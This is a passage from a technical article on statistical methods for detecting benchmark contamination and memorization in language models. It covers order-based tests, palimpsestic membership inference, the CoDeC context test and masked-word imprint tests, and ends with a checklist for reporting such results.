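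Oren and colleagues validated the test by training a model with 1.4 billion parameters on 20.2 billion tokens, including ten small test sets. For the three sets they inserted once, the p-values were 0.16, 0.46 and 0.48. For the sets they inserted 10 times, the highest p-value was about 2 × 10⁻¹¹. In further runs, the test needed around four copies to detect a set reliably. This is more sensitive than NLL typically is for single items, because the test pools weak evidence from hundreds of them, although the training set was also very small by today's standards.

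Oren and colleagues then applied their test to four public models and eight benchmarks. The clearest sign of contamination was a p-value of 0.001 for Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions. Since this was one of 31 tests, a Bonferroni correction would require a p-value below 0.0016, and they warn against reading much into a result so close to that threshold.

The test fails if the published order is not random. Numbered items, items sorted by topic or duplicates placed side by side can make the original order more probable for any model. Oren and colleagues checked for this with BioMedLM, a model trained only on medical literature, which should show no preference for the original order. On MMLU they had to leave out 14 subject files because the test flagged models that couldn't have trained on them, and they no longer regard their MMLU result as proof. They recommend that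 benchmark authors shuffle their items and say so.

### The order of training

Developers usually randomize the order of training data, and models tend to remember recently seen text better. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, use both facts to test whether one model derives from another.

Potts (2026), in *The archai of palimpsestic memorization*, reports that after OLMo 2 7B trained once on a single text, the text's average NLL fell from about 2.74 to 2.48 within 25 training steps, then slowly rose to between 2.50 and 2.55. The same happens to every batch, so at any later point the most recent batches tend to have the lowest NLL. Potts reports no such pattern for a model trained on a different sequence of batches.

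If text i came at position tᵢ in training, the test statistic is the Spearman correlation

$$\rho\big(\log p(x_i),\,t_i\big)$$

Some texts are much easier to predict than others, but shuffling makes an easy text equally likely to come early or late. A significant correlation is therefore strong evidence that the model went through that training run. Kuditipudi and colleagues improve the test by subtracting the log-likelihood under an independent reference model, which cuts the amount of text they need by about a factor of ten.

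The correlations are tiny, typically between 0.001 and 0.1, so the test needs many texts. With 1,000 texts, chance produces correlations of around 0.03 in either direction, so a real correlation of 0.01 couldn't be distinguished from chance. With a million texts, 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero. Kuditipudi and colleagues obtained p-values of at most 10⁻⁸ for all but six of more than 40 fine-tuned Pythia and OLMo models. They also found strong evidence (a p-value of 10⁻⁶⁰) that one widely used Pythia model had trained on a different version of the Pile from the one in its documentation.

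A correlation of 0.01 accounts for 0.01% of the variation in log-likelihood, so a text's position in training barely predicts its NLL. The test also depends on the order of the data. A Pythia model trained on nearly the same texts in a different order showed a correlation near zero. The test can therefore prove that a model learned from a particular sequence of data, but it can't rule out that the model saw the same texts in another order. Outsiders can rarely use it because developers seldom publish the training order, though Kuditipudi and colleagues suggest that a developer could disclose the order of a subset, such as the Wikipedia pages.

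### Adding other items as context

Another way to control for an item's difficulty is to compare the model's predictions of the same item in two contexts. In Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), the evaluator scores each item alone and then again after another item from the same benchmark. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, reason that an example of the format and style should help a model that is new to the benchmark. A model trained on the benchmark has already learned the format, and another memorized item may interfere with its recall of the one being scored.

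The score is the share of items that become harder to predict:

$$S=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\log p(x_i\mid \text{another item})<\log p(x_i)\big]$$

Both log-probabilities are averages per token, and the bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If 850 of 1,000 items get worse, the score is 85%. Zawalski and colleagues leave out the first 10 tokens of each item, where the change of text matters most, and average over five random choices of context.

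For whole datasets, CoDeC separated training data from unseen data with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.757 for plain loss. This result is weaker than it looks because the two groups were different kinds of data. The training data included large sections of the Pile, while the unseen data included recent benchmarks and news. Items from a benchmark with a fixed format help predict one another much more than random web pages do, whether or not the model trained on them.

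Experiments that followed the same dataset over time are more convincing. Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned four models on datasets that included both familiar and unseen material, and the CoDeC scores consistently rose above 90%. But after they fine-tuned a model on part of MMLU, its score was also high on MMLU questions it had not trained on. CoDeC evidently detects familiarity with a type of question, which a model can gain from legitimate training on similar questions. This also makes CoDeC sensitive to altered copies, which the item-order test misses.

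Most unseen datasets scored below 20%, but some reached 60%. Zawalski and colleagues treat scores above 80% as a warning sign and recommend comparing several models on the same dataset. They acknowledge that even a high score does not prove the dataset was in the training data.

### Words that the context can't supply

Evaluators can also test whether a model knows details it could hardly have worked out, such as Marta's name and the 14 loaves in the baker problem. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (Ravichander, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) hides one such word at a time and asks the model to fill it in. This method doesn't require token probabilities, so it also works on closed models.

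One test for memorization hides words in a passage and checks whether the tested model can restore them. It hides words that BERT, the reference model, finds improbable or ranks below many alternatives. BERT is a suitable reference because a small model is less likely to have memorized the text itself. A variant of the test also excludes any word that other small models can guess. For fiction, a passage counts as memorized only if the tested model restores at least two hidden words.

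One test of GPT-4 used about 8,000 passages, half from well-known books and half from books published in 2023. When the test hid characters' names, 82.2% of the passages it flagged came from the well-known books (its precision), and it flagged 75.3% of all the passages from those books. Checking how closely the model continued a passage from its opening had a precision of only 56.8%, barely better than chance.

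Because the two halves of the set are about equal, these figures imply a false-positive rate of around 16%, which is far too high for a claim about a single item. The controls are also newer books, which brings the usual problems of a difference in date. Names are a doubtful choice for famous novels, since a model can learn them from reviews. Results on news were weaker. For *New York Times* articles that GPT-4 had allegedly memorized, the best precision was 70%, and at that precision the test found only 14% of them. The controls were CNN articles, which differ in both outlet and date.

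For benchmarks, the method would be stronger if the evaluator also hid the names and numbers in newly written word problems and counted how often the model guessed them correctly. The evaluator would have to exclude any number that the model could calculate from the rest of the problem. If the model then restores 2% of hidden details in new problems and 30% in published ones, skill at arithmetic can't explain the difference.

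### What to report

The checklist below combines the requirements of these methods, including Anand's recommendations for completion tests.

1. State whether the claim is about contamination, memorization or an inflated score, and whether it concerns single items or a whole dataset.
2. Specify the scored tokens, the context, and whether the NLL is a sum or an average. Fix these choices before looking at the results.
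3. Describe how the controls were chosen, how many there are, and how closely they match the tested items in source, date, format and length. Check them for near-copies of training text, and check that a blind classifier can't tell them from the tested items.
4. Give the false-positive rate on the controls, the number of items tested and any correction for multiple tests.
5. Show how far the flagged items are beyond the cut-off, since a narrow pass is weaker evidence than a wide one.
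6. Break the results down by length. In completion tests, show the model at most 60% of each problem, leave at least 15 words to complete, and prefer exact matches to partial ones.
7. Compare models from different families on the same items, and say which of them may also have trained on the benchmark.
8. Report a negative result as a failure to find evidence, along with the smallest number of copies that the test can reliably detect.
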